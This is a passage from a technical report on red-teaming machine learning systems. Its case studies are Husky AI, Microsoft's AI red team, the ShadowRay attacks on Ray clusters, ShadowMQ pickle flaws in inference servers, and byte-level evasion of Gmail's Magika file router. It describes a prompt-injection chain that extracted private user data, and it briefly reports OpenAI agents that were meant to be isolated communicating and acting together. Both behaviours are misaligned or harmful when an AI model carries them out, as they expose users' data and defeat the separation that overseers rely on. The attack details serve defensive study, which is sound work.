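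To finish the attack, Rehberger copied the altered file over the original and restarted the web server. He later added a check that compares the file's hash with a recorded value before the server loads it. An attacker now has to alter both the file and the recorded hash, as Embrace The Red explains. Whether this is much harder depends on where the hash is stored. If it is on the same server, an intruder with an engineer's login may be able to change both. In a 2024 post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger showed that the model file's format can carry hidden code, as pickle can, and tried out tools for detecting such files.

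Rehberger had rated the notebook's defences as strong enough because an attacker would first need to break into the development environment. But while editing notebooks in Microsoft's widely used Visual Studio Code, he noticed that the editor's Python extension displayed error messages without making them safe, so code hidden in a message could run. If a notebook connected to a remote server, whoever controlled that server could supply the message without touching the notebook file. According to NIST's *CVE-2020-16977 Detail*, an attacker could use the flaw to run code with the user's own rights. Rehberger says in *CVE 2020-16977* that he reported it on 25 August 2020 and that Microsoft had a fix by 28 September.

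He demonstrated these faults separately, but an attacker could combine them. The attacker could use a malicious error message to take control of the engineer's computer, use the SSH agent to log in to the production server, and then replace the model. This attack doesn't require fooling the original model. The threat model listed the defences at the first two steps as adequate, in both cases based on assumptions about how an attacker would get in.

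Rehberger designed Husky AI, knew everything about it and chose what to attack, so his results can't show how common such faults are in business systems. In the series overview, he concludes that well-known techniques such as stealing logins and exploiting weak access control put machine learning systems at risk, as do specialised attacks.

### Microsoft's ontology and the video service

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products, some of them bare models and others complete applications. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe each finding with a fixed set of terms, which they call an ontology. One of their cases is an application that processes video:

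| Term | What it records | The video case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | A video-processing application |
| Actor | The person the red team imitates | A hostile user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps | Scan the application's services, upload a malicious file, read the response |
| Weakness | The fault that makes the attack possible | Server-side request forgery |
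| Impact | The harm that follows | Access to internal resources and greater privileges |

The actor the team imitates can be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when nobody was trying to produce it.

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send a request for them. The server is inside the company's network, so it can reach machines that outsiders can't. The video application used an old version of FFmpeg, a library for converting video and audio. The testers uploaded a crafted playlist file, a type of file that normally tells a player where to fetch the pieces of a video. The application's response included details of internal resources.

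Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report a separate test of the model, but the steps of the attack suggest that one would have revealed nothing about FFmpeg. Testers would have supplied videos and questions and judged the answers, and they might have reported harmful or inaccurate ones. But no step of the attack depends on what the model does, so the internal network would have been just as exposed even if the model had behaved perfectly.

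The fault is still in a component, FFmpeg, and a scan of software versions could have flagged the old release. The developers updated FFmpeg to remove the known flaw and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access, which limits what an attacker could do with another flaw.

The other four case studies concern a model that obeys harmful instructions written on an image, a model that can run a telephone scam, a chatbot's replies to distressed users, and gender bias in generated pictures. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute all four problems to the model itself, mostly to insufficient safety training. In the first case, the testers sent their images straight to the model's interface, so a model test found the problem. The case studies as a whole therefore show that testing only models can miss serious faults, but not that most serious faults are outside the model.

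### Choosing what to test

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start from a possible harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. A list of attacks on a language model wouldn't show that its mistakes matter far more when it summarises patients' records than when it helps a novelist.

A model's capabilities also limit which attacks are worth testing. Some large models understand instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. A small model may not, so testing it for hidden base64 instructions would probably waste time. Larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series also followed instructions better, which makes a model more helpful but may make it easier for prompts to override its safety training.

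Academic researchers often create evasion attacks by calculating gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the output. This takes a lot of computing and usually requires full access to the model. The Microsoft team found that simple methods often worked as well or better, especially in combination. In one operation, testers wrote prompts in languages with little training data to find the names of an application's internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and running the script let them extract private user data. Testing the model alone could have revealed that it followed the injected instructions, but not which functions the application had or what data those functions could reach.

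Some attacks involve no weakness in the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite outside researchers who reconstructed encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the transmitted pieces. The remedy was a safer way to transmit the data. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* also notes that unaddressed conventional threats help attackers carry out attacks on models.

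### The procedure, step by step

Rehberger and Microsoft follow a similar course in their work, though neither sets out a single fixed procedure. This course also overlaps with NVIDIA's assessment phases. The bank's fraud service can serve as an example.

To scope the assessment, the red team and the bank first agree on the harm that matters, which is stolen money, the attackers to imitate, such as a gang with stolen card numbers, and what the testers must not do. Flooding the live payment system could stop honest customers from shopping, so that test needs to run on a copy. Rehberger similarly suggested a tabletop exercise for tampering with test images because doing it for real seemed risky.

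In reconnaissance, the testers find out what an attacker could learn. From outside, they might time the bank's responses and find that payments go through whenever a response takes about 200 milliseconds. From inside, they would list hosts, software versions and accounts, and compare these with the design documents. Any difference is useful because the threat model describes the system as documented.

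The testers then examine each part. They send the model unusual payments, scan the inference server's software for known flaws, check who can write to the registry and measure how many requests per second the server can handle. They should also test the interface assumptions. For the blocking rule, this means withholding the score and recording what the rule does. The result will match the specification, so a tester who only records failures would leave it out.

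The testers chain such notes into attack paths. For each finding, including behaviour that meets its specification, they write down what an attacker needs to use it and what the attacker gains. One finding leads to another when the first gives the attacker what the second requires. The editor flaw and the SSH agent are linked this way, as are the flood and the blocking rule's fallback at the bank.

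An attack path that works on paper may fail in practice, so the testers try it on the assembled system and measure the harm. They could send 100 simulated thefts through a full copy of the payment service during a flood and count how many the bank blocks. The copy needs the same time limits, network rules and fallback as the real service, or the result won't apply to it. If the system includes a generative model, the testers need to repeat each attempt because the output varies. In their study of gender bias, Microsoft's testers sent each prompt to the image generator 50 times.

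The report should contain the exact steps, the weakness at each step and the measured harm, so that others can repeat the attack. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes. This division works well for the old copy of FFmpeg, which has one obvious owner. But for the bank's flood attack, someone must decide whether to enlarge the server, change the fallback or both, so one person has to be responsible for the whole path.

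In the retest, the team repeats the original attack, tries variations and then runs the whole path again. If the bank's engineers raised the server's limit to 5,000 requests per second, a flood of 4,000 would fail, but a flood of 6,000 might succeed. Fixes can also introduce new risks. If the rule refused every payment without a score, a flood would stop honest customers from buying. Microsoft used several rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models for this reason. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim as making attacks more expensive, because no system is ever completely secure.

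The steps need different access and different people:

| Step | Access needed | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Design documents, and staff who can authorise the test | Threat modelling, knowledge of the business |
| Reconnaissance | An ordinary user's access, then internal inventories | Network and application security |
| Testing each part | Model interface or file, hosts, source code, settings | Machine learning for the model, software security for the rest |
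| Chaining | All the findings in one place | Broad knowledge of how the parts connect |
| System-level test | A realistic copy, or carefully limited live access | Attack skills, measurement, operations |
| Reporting | Logs and records of the tests | Clear writing, judgement of severity |
| Retesting | The repaired system, with the original attacks | The skills that found the fault |

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could judge whether an answer contained hate speech but were less reliable at judging answers about medicine or cybersecurity, so the team turned to specialists for those subjects.

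### Whether red teaming concentrates too much on models

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming has lost much of its original purpose. It began with the Prussian army's war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and military planners later used it to challenge their own assumptions. According to the paper, AI developers mostly use it to find flaws in existing generative models. This neglects how a model interacts with users and other software, and it comes too late to question the design.

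Majumdar and colleagues propose keeping model tests, which they call micro-level red teaming, and adding a macro level that covers seven stages from a system's inception to its retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. At deployment, it would ask how the system behaves under real traffic and when a service it relies on fails. Asking this would lead the team to the bank's blocking rule. Majumdar and colleagues recommend fallbacks for such failures, but the bank's case shows that a team would have to attack the fallback as well as confirm that it exists.

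Another level covers risks that arise from interactions, especially among agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated and acted together, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which the evaluation organisation METR published that August. Testing one agent alone could not have shown how a group would behave.

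Majumdar and colleagues present an argument and a plan but test neither. They acknowledge that companies would have to reorganise, that cybersecurity methods may not suit systems that behave probabilistically, and that tools for tracing weaknesses across components still need to be developed. The plan's breadth is also a problem, because a team that must examine a project's purpose, its effects on society and its network settings may not have time to examine any of them well.

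Model tests have practical advantages that are hard to match with system tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues favour attacks on whole systems, but they note that benchmarks make it easy to compare models on the same data and take much less human effort. Automation also helps, and the team's open-source tool, PyRIT, generates attacks and scores the answers. Rehberger's test of 100,000 random images would have taken far longer through a public interface that limits requests. A model test can also expose a weakness that every product built on the model might inherit.

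Bullwinkel and colleagues warn, however, that two applications built on the same model may be vulnerable to very different attacks, and that a successful attack on the model may not work in the product. The bank could keep its monthly model tests and repeat the system test whenever somebody changes a time limit, a network rule or the fallback. It may also need to repeat the system test if a new model is slower than the last one.

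Interviews provide some support for the claim that practice concentrates on models. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use datasets for red teaming language models. Twenty treated the work as searching possible prompts for ones that succeed, and 19 tested only single exchanges. Success rates and coverage of possible prompts were typical measures.

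This evidence is weaker than it looks because of the sample. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students, only three came from industry, and the researchers excluded work on security exploits when they selected candidates. People who build prompt datasets will naturally describe red teaming in terms of prompts. The interviews provide little information about security teams inside companies, which may routinely test networks and software.

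In earlier interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organisations, Siva Kumar and colleagues found nearly the opposite imbalance, with the emphasis still on conventional security. One security analyst worried most about targeted phishing emails and malware, and thought attacks on models sounded "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Yet when asked which attack on a machine learning system would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning and none chose flaws in software dependencies, the kind of fault that later exposed the video service.

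These interviews took place before chatbots became common, and the two groups do different jobs, so the results don't show that practice shifted from one extreme to the other. They fit a simpler explanation, that model specialists test models, security staff test networks, and few people are responsible for the connections. Microsoft's team could test the claim more directly by counting how many of its serious findings needed only the model, only the surrounding software, or both, a count its report doesn't give.

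## Ray and the inference servers: faults in infrastructure and shared software

An attacker who controls the infrastructure and technology layers can read or change almost everything that goes into a model, even though the layers themselves contain no model. The best-documented case is Ray, an open-source framework that spreads machine learning work over many computers. Since at least early 2024, criminals have run their own programs on other people's Ray clusters without fooling a model or bypassing a login.

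### What Ray does

The largest models don't fit in one machine's memory, and smaller ones train faster when many machines share the work. A data scientist sends a Ray cluster a job, usually a Python program, and Ray divides it among the machines. The same cluster can prepare data, train a model and serve its predictions, so one product can handle several pipeline steps. Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use Ray in production, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* describes a common combination in which developers build models with PyTorch, serve them with vLLM and distribute the work with Ray.

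Users can submit jobs through Ray's dashboard, a web interface for monitoring and controlling the cluster. Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who was submitting them, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could run a program on the cluster. Oligo Security found that many clusters gave these programs full administrator rights.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

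Security researchers reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. Anyscale, which develops Ray, fixed four and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which concerns the open job interface.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that the open interface is neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray exists to run code that users send it, so its security boundary lies outside the cluster, and users must keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared users would trust it too much and neglect the security of their networks. It accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer of defence.

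NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) states that a remote attacker can run arbitrary code and includes Anyscale's objection. It marks the entry "Disputed", which means the organisers of the CVE catalogue have not decided who is right. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-48022* calls the behaviour a flaw and attributes it to insufficient input validation, while NVD classes it as server-side request forgery, the same type of weakness as in Microsoft's video service. Oligo blames the lack of authorisation, which seems closest to the problem, because a valid job from a stranger does as much damage as a malformed one.

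Anyscale promises that only authorised people can run code on a Ray cluster, provided that only trusted people and machines can reach it. Its critics don't dispute this, but they object that the condition fails too often for a widely used product to depend on it. The disagreement is about who has to restrict that access.

Anyscale's best evidence is that Ray's documentation stated the assumption openly. But Oligo Security found many ready-made deployment templates that made the dashboard listen on every network interface, and says that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters, encouraged users to expose the dashboard. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the job interface. According to the notes for Ray's port-checking tool, however, listening on every interface usually doesn't put a cluster on the internet, because the surrounding network blocks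 outside traffic. A template's author therefore can't know whether it will expose a particular company's cluster.

If Anyscale's specification is right, the attacks on Ray are an emergent risk. Ray runs the jobs it receives and the firewall passes the traffic its settings allow, but together they let strangers run jobs. If the specification should have required Ray to identify who sent a job, the attacks exploit a component fault.

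### Two waves of attacks

Oligo disclosed the first attacks on 26 March 2024, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. Oligo called the flaw ShadowRay because many scanners ignore disputed entries and so did not report it. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo found in early November 2025.

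| | Reported in March 2024 | Reported in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest sign | Possibly 5 September 2023; first mining program seen was installed on 21 February 2024 | Possibly September 2024 |
| Scale | Hundreds of compromised clusters | Includes a cluster of more than 1,000 machines; no total |
| Taken | Computing power, password hashes | Computing power, database credentials |
| Within the attackers' reach | Models, production databases, login keys, tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and Stripe accounts | Models, source code, user data, cloud credentials |

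Both groups mainly used the compromised machines to mine cryptocurrency. Machines with graphics processors are attractive for this because they are expensive to rent. Oligo estimated that the machines the first wave might have compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. The estimate is based on rental prices, so it doesn't measure the attackers' profit or the victims' losses.

In the second wave, one server gave access to a compressed archive of 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the archive was exposed, but not that anyone copied it. They do say the attackers took database credentials, which gave full control of a production database.

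The attackers used Ray's scheduling features to spread to every machine in a cluster, then searched from those machines for other open clusters. They limited their programs to about 60% of the processors to avoid attention. On one machine, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while a hidden program was using 23.9 gigabytes of their memory.

GitLab removed the account that distributed the attackers' software on 5 November. The attackers reappeared on GitHub on 10 November, and when GitHub blocked them a week later, they created a new account within two hours. The takedowns slowed them only briefly because the clusters were still open.

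The number of victims is uncertain. In 2024, Oligo reported "thousands" of compromised servers in its headline but hundreds of clusters in its text. Two days after the disclosure, Censys reported 315 affected hosts worldwide in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). These counts may be compatible, since a cluster with many machines may expose only one of them to the internet. For 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000, but at over 200,000 elsewhere in the same report. Some of these are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised.

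Most of the detail comes from Oligo, which sells software to detect such attacks. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024, but it relies on security researchers' findings, so it adds little independent confirmation. But Anyscale responded to Oligo's evidence by releasing a tool for finding exposed clusters, which suggests it took the reports seriously.

### How Ray's defaults changed

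A later flaw showed that the assumption of a closed network could fail even on a developer's laptop. Ray running on a laptop accepts jobs from that machine, and a web browser on the laptop can also send requests. Ray tried to detect and reject browser requests, but a malicious web page could bypass the check in Firefox and Safari and run commands on the developer's computer. GCVE's *GHSA-Q279-JHRF-CC6V* (2025) reproduces an advisory that attributes the flaw to the "longstanding decision" not to authenticate the job interface.

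Anyscale fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-62593, in Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025. Saglam (2026) reports in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it on 17 August 2026 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to act.

The same release introduced token authentication. When it is enabled, every machine in the cluster and every user's program must present the same secret token, and Ray rejects requests without it. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, calls the feature "opt-out", but his 2026 post calls it opt-in, and an advisory from the security company VulnCheck also says it was off by default.

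VulnCheck rated this default 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The default briefly had its own CVE number, but the CVE programme withdrew the entry. According to the notice in Averlon's *CVE-2025-34351*, this was partly because the default was not a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's own security model for Ray, and partly because the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

Ray's documentation sets out how the default changes:

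| Ray release | Token authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Not available |
| 2.52.0 | Available, but off unless the user turns it on |
| 2.59 | On when a script starts a cluster on its own machine; a cluster started from the command line uses a token if there is one, and otherwise starts with a warning |
| 2.61 | On for every cluster, unless the user turns it off |

Under the 2.61 rules, a cluster started from the command line without a token fails to start, whereas previously it would have run without authentication. Users can still turn authentication off on every machine. According to Ray's documentation, tokens don't expire, and anyone watching an unencrypted connection can read them. All users share one token, so Ray can't use it to distinguish a junior analyst from an administrator. Clusters still also need network protection, which some platform vendors now supply. Red Hat,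 for example, builds a restricted network for Ray into OpenShift AI 3.0.

### ShadowMQ: the same fault in several inference servers

Deserialisation turns stored or transmitted bytes back into program objects. Deserialising a pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, can run code hidden in it, so a program that unpickles a message from an untrusted sender may run that sender's code.

NVIDIA's red team had warned about pickle in model files. Inference servers for large language models also use pickle internally, where engineers are less likely to notice it. These servers often consist of several processes, sometimes on separate machines, that pass work to one another through a messaging library. One popular library, ZeroMQ, has a Python function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. In November 2025, the company that had uncovered the Ray attacks reported that several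 servers used this function on connections without authentication, a pattern it named ShadowMQ.

| Project | CVE number | Position when the report appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Old engine not repaired; a newer engine without the fault had become the default |
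| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed |
| SGLang | None | Partly fixed |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system | None | Not fixed |

The fault spread at least partly through copying. SGLang's developers noted in a code comment that they had adapted the file from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed the same logic from both projects. Reusing code is normal in open-source software, but the copied lines were safe only if no processes other than the server's own could reach the connection, and nothing in the code enforced that.

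vLLM's maintainers made the same argument as Anyscale. The fault affected only deployments that spread the old engine over several machines, and the maintainers advised anyone with such a deployment to keep it on a secure network. That is a reasonable decision for an engine they were retiring, although it leaves existing users to check whether their network is as closed as the code requires.

Each of these is a component fault that a competent review of any one server could find, but the review wouldn't reveal that the other servers have it too. An assessor who found it in Llama Stack in 2024 would have reported it to Meta and closed the case once Meta fixed it. A CVE entry names a product and its versions, so a scanner checking for the Llama Stack entry would not have flagged SGLang.

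Inventories of software dependencies don't help much with copied code either. They list the packages a product installs, so a company can use them to find every product with a flawed version of ZeroMQ, but they don't list copied lines. A fix to the original code doesn't reach the copies. To find those, somebody has to search every product's code for the copied pattern.

A shared fault also undermines backups. Suppose the bank runs its letter-summarising model on vLLM and keeps SGLang ready in case vLLM fails. Separate assessments might treat the two products as independent, but one attack technique could work on both. As with the three email controls, a second product helps less the more its failures overlap with those of the first.

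### What a scan can establish

A scan of these layers can show fairly well which versions are running, which machines outsiders can reach, and whether those machines require a login, but for Ray each of these findings needs qualification.

Version numbers are the easiest evidence to collect but can be the most misleading. OSV, a database that many scanners use, lists only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 in its entry for the disputed flaw, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023). The open job interface also existed in later releases, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report attacks on up-to-date versions. A scanner that checks version numbers against that entry would therefore pass a cluster running a later release, even if anybody could take it over. The version is a good guide for CVE-2025-62593, because every release from 2.52.0 onwards has the fix.

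Exposure is harder to test because it depends on the whole network. The tool in Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) lists the ports a cluster is using and has a server on the internet try to connect to them. If the connection fails, the cluster may still be open, because a firewall can forward a different outside port to Ray. The test can also miss open clusters that run in containers. If the connection succeeds, something is listening, but the tool doesn't check whether it is Ray or whether it requires a login. Because the tool tests only connections from the internet, it doesn't show whether an intruder already inside the company's network could reach the cluster.

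An assessor has to test authentication separately, because even a new version of Ray may be running with tokens turned off. In servers affected by ShadowMQ, the vulnerable connections carry messages between internal processes, so the assessor has to check them even if the public interface requires a login.

A scan may accurately report an old, exposed Ray cluster with no login. Ray's port checker warns that anything running on such a cluster, or anything the cluster "has had access to", could be at risk. The scan can't show what that includes, because the dashboard looks the same whether the cluster runs a student's experiment or trains the model a bank uses to decide which payments to refuse.

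### From an open cluster to a blocked payment

Suppose the bank's monthly training job runs on a Ray cluster that somebody has accidentally opened to the internet. The damage depends on what else the cluster does and which passwords and keys it holds:

| What the cluster does or holds | Pipeline step | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Password for the payment database | Data collection | Copy customers' records or change fraud labels |
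| Feature job | Data processing | Alter the numbers the model learns from |
| Training job | Training | Teach the model to trust a gang's shop |
| Evaluation step | Evaluation | Make a bad model appear to pass |
| Permission to write to the model registry | Deployment | Replace the approved model |

Any of the last four rows could change the scores that reach the blocking rule, and so which payments the bank refuses. This could happen even if the payment host, the inference server and the rule were all secure and working correctly.

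The hash check that would have caught a changed file in the open bucket doesn't help here. A hash recorded at evaluation proves only that the file hasn't changed since then. If the intruder tampered with the training job, the bank would record the hash of a model that was already bad, and the inference server would accept it.

Cleaning the cluster and retraining may not be enough either. If the intruder changed labels in the payment database, the retrained model would learn from the altered labels. An intruder who took the database password could also get back in after the bank closed the dashboard. The bank therefore has to replace every password and key the cluster held and compare the labels with a copy from before the intrusion.

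The bank also has to decide how far back to look. In the first Ray campaign, the earliest mining program that Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024, but a server linked to it had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023. If the bank faced the same uncertainty and produced a new model each month, it would have to treat five or six more models as suspect.

Neither of Oligo Security's reports describes a model that an attacker had altered. Oligo says the intruders had enough access to affect models' accuracy or infect models during training. Most of the intruders wanted computing power, and tampering with a victim's model would have earned them nothing and might have drawn attention. If the bank found only a mining program, it could reasonably treat tampering as unlikely. It couldn't rule out tampering, because several criminal groups were fighting over the same clusters in 2025,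 and the group whose program the bank found might not have been the only one there.

To investigate further, the bank needs records of which jobs ran on the cluster and when, which data each job read, which model files it wrote, and which of those files went into production. A network scan doesn't produce these records, but the bank's data scientists may have most of them in their experiment tracker. If the tracker ran on the same cluster, the intruder could have edited its records too, so the bank would need a copy stored somewhere the cluster could not write to.

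## Two malware-detection pipelines: Gmail's file router and the OBELISK experiment

The intruders on the Ray clusters didn't have to fool a model. Attackers have more reason to fool the models in a malware detector, because those models help decide whether a malicious file gets through, and the attacker chooses every byte of that file. Two recent studies measured the effects of attacking a model inside such a detector. One examined Gmail, and the other examined OBELISK, a research system that its builders could take apart and reassemble in different ways.

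### How layered malware detection works

Malware is software that harms the person who runs it, for example by stealing passwords. Detectors usually run several layers of checks, starting with the ones that need the least computation.

The first layer uses signatures, which are patterns found in malware that analysts have already studied. Analysts often write them as rules for YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns. Each rule lists text or byte sequences and a condition for flagging a file, such as finding any two of them. A detector may combine this blocklist with an allowlist of files known to be harmless. Checking signatures takes hundredths of a second, but it misses malware that nobody has seen before.

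Static analysis examines a file without running it. Software extracts features such as the file's structure and the system functions it calls, and a machine learning model uses them to estimate the probability that the file is malicious. This takes a fraction of a second but can miss a program that downloads its harmful part after it starts.

Dynamic analysis runs the file in an isolated environment, or in an emulator, which is software that imitates a computer. It records what the file does, such as which network addresses it contacts, and another model classifies the record. This often takes several seconds per file, and some malware evades the analysis by doing nothing harmful when it detects isolation.

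A file normally stops at the first layer that raises an alarm, so each layer changes the mix of files that the next one receives. The layers also share one allowance for false alarms. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, collected about 2,700 public YARA rules and found that they flagged 0.96% of harmless test files. If the whole detector may flag only 1% of harmless files, the rules use up nearly all of the allowance before a model checks any files, a problem that a test of the rules alone might not reveal. Developers can reduce a model's false alarms by adjusting its threshold, but a YARA rule has no such threshold.

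### Gmail's file router

Gmail first checks attachments for signatures. It then identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as a PDF scanner for PDFs, because running every scanner on every file would take too much computation. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied what happens when an attacker interferes with this routing.

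Magika, one of Gmail's routers, is a small neural network that Google developed and released as open source. Google also uses it to route files in Drive and Safe Browsing, and it processes hundreds of billions of files a week. The model reads 512 bytes from each of the beginning, middle and end of a file, then picks the most likely of 113 file types (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, *Magika*, 2024).

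Magika had an average F1 score of 99% on a test set of 1.2 million files, compared with 88% for the best older tool. An F1 score combines precision and recall. For PDFs, precision is the share of files labelled as PDFs that are PDFs, and recall is the share of PDFs that are labelled correctly. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that Magika sends Microsoft Office malware scanners several million files a day that they would otherwise not have scanned.

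The 99% score shows little about how well Magika identifies files whose senders are trying to fool it. The researchers took many of their samples from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with multiple antivirus engines, and left out any that an engine had flagged as malicious. Malicious files are more likely to disguise their type, so including them would have made the correct labels less reliable. Leaving them out was reasonable for measuring accuracy on ordinary files.

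Magika's developers wrote that the model needed significant work before it could resist deliberate attacks, and they invited outsiders to look for such attacks. Gmail still added Magika to its existing type checks because Magika was more accurate for many important file types. For those types, the scanners then depended on Magika's resistance to attack.

The PDF scanner's guarantee is that it detects malicious PDFs among the files it receives. Gmail needs a stronger guarantee, that malicious PDFs don't reach inboxes. The scanner's guarantee supports this only under the interface assumption that every PDF reaches the scanner. Magika's test supported that assumption only for ordinary files.

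### What a few changed bytes do to the router

At the time of the study, Gmail used the same version of Magika that anyone could download. This gave Nasr and colleagues white-box access, so they could calculate which changes to a file would most alter the model's output.

They began with 1,130 files, ten of each type, and ignored whether the files would still work afterwards. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them. A second, more realistic test covered seven common formats, including PDFs, ZIP archives and Word documents, and changed only bytes that don't affect how a file opens or runs. Changing 13 of these bytes was enough in 90% of cases. With no limit on the number of bytes changed, the attack always succeeded.

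Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, even one that contains several million, so an attack that changes 13 of those bytes alters about 0.85% of the model's input. Nasr and colleagues consider this similar to successful attacks on other kinds of model, so it isn't evidence that Magika is unusually fragile. Reading only a small sample saves time, but it also means an attacker needs to change fewer bytes.

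The researchers checked that malicious files still did harm after the changes, but only for the files in their demonstration, not for every format.

### One PDF through the whole pipeline

The 90% figure is the router's failure rate, not the share of malware that could get through Gmail. The evidence about the whole pipeline comes from a separate demonstration with one PDF.

Nasr and colleagues got permission from the Gmail team and chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect. They altered it so that Magika and simpler type checks would misidentify it, and removed the .pdf extension from its name. They then sent it from one account to another that they controlled, and Gmail delivered it.

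Removing the extension was necessary because Gmail also has rules based on file extensions. It appears to send any .pdf file to the PDF scanner without relying on Magika, and it refuses .exe files immediately. A PDF that kept its extension would probably have reached the right scanner even with the 13 changed bytes. The missing extension also makes the attack less useful, because the recipient's computer has to determine how to open the file without it. Ubuntu 22 opened the file as a PDF, but other systems may not, and some people would hesitate to open it.

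The demonstration proves that an attack path through the whole pipeline existed, but one file isn't enough to estimate a success rate. The researchers state that the correct scanner would have caught the unaltered file, but they don't report a control run confirming this. The omission matters because they had picked a PDF that common scanners missed. Measuring the rate would require sending many malicious files of several types, each in its original and altered forms, and comparing how many of each Gmail delivered.

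### A secret key in front of the model

The researchers also looked for a defence that would stop the router from being the weakest part of the pipeline. The simplest option was to retrain Magika and keep the new version private. An attacker would then have to develop the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also worked on Gmail's. With one substitute and ten changed bytes, such attacks worked 35% of the time. But an attacker who trained many substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them could do almost as well as one who had the real model.

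Changing the model's architecture, or the parts of the file it reads, had the same weakness. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which developers add attacked files to the training data with their correct labels. Training the model against attacks that changed ten bytes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it against attacks that changed 15 bytes reduced its accuracy to below 90%. At Gmail's scale, even the smaller drop would affect a very large number of files.

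Gmail adopted a defence that scrambles the input before the model reads it. It divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and puts each block through one round of AES, a standard encryption method, using a secret key. The developers train a private model on the scrambled blocks. Complete encryption would hide the patterns the model needs, but one round leaves enough for it to identify file types. An attacker who knows the method can train substitute models with other keys, but a change that fools them will usually look quite different once scrambled with Gmail's key. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

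Nasr and colleagues tested the defence by simulating an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with different keys. The attack succeeded 20% of the time with 50 changed bytes.

| | Before the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has | The exact model Gmail uses | 512 substitutes, without Gmail's key |
| Bytes changed | 13 | 50 |
| Router misidentifies the file | 90% | 20% |

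This is a large improvement, but the two results involve attackers with different knowledge, so some of the improvement comes from keeping the model private rather than from scrambling. An attacker who obtained both the private model and its key could still succeed. The number of changed bytes is also only a rough measure of difficulty, since an attacker can change more than 50, and changing many at random can also confuse the model. The 20% is again a result for the router alone, and the researchers didn't report another test of the whole pipeline.

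The defence doesn't automatically protect other organisations that use Magika. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month and introduces a version that recognises over 200 file types. A company that used the public model to choose malware scanners would give attackers the same white-box access that the researchers had. The researchers measured their success rates on the earlier version, so those rates may not apply exactly to the new one.

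The misrouting was an emergent risk if Magika only had to identify ordinary files correctly, but it would have been a component fault if Gmail had required Magika to withstand deliberate changes. Nasr and colleagues describe the general problem as one component becoming a weak point while the others still work as designed.

### OBELISK's three levels

Researchers outside Google can't switch off one of Gmail's layers to see how much it contributes. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, avoided this problem by building their own detector. OBELISK checks Windows programs and follows the general design that antivirus companies describe in public. It has three levels:

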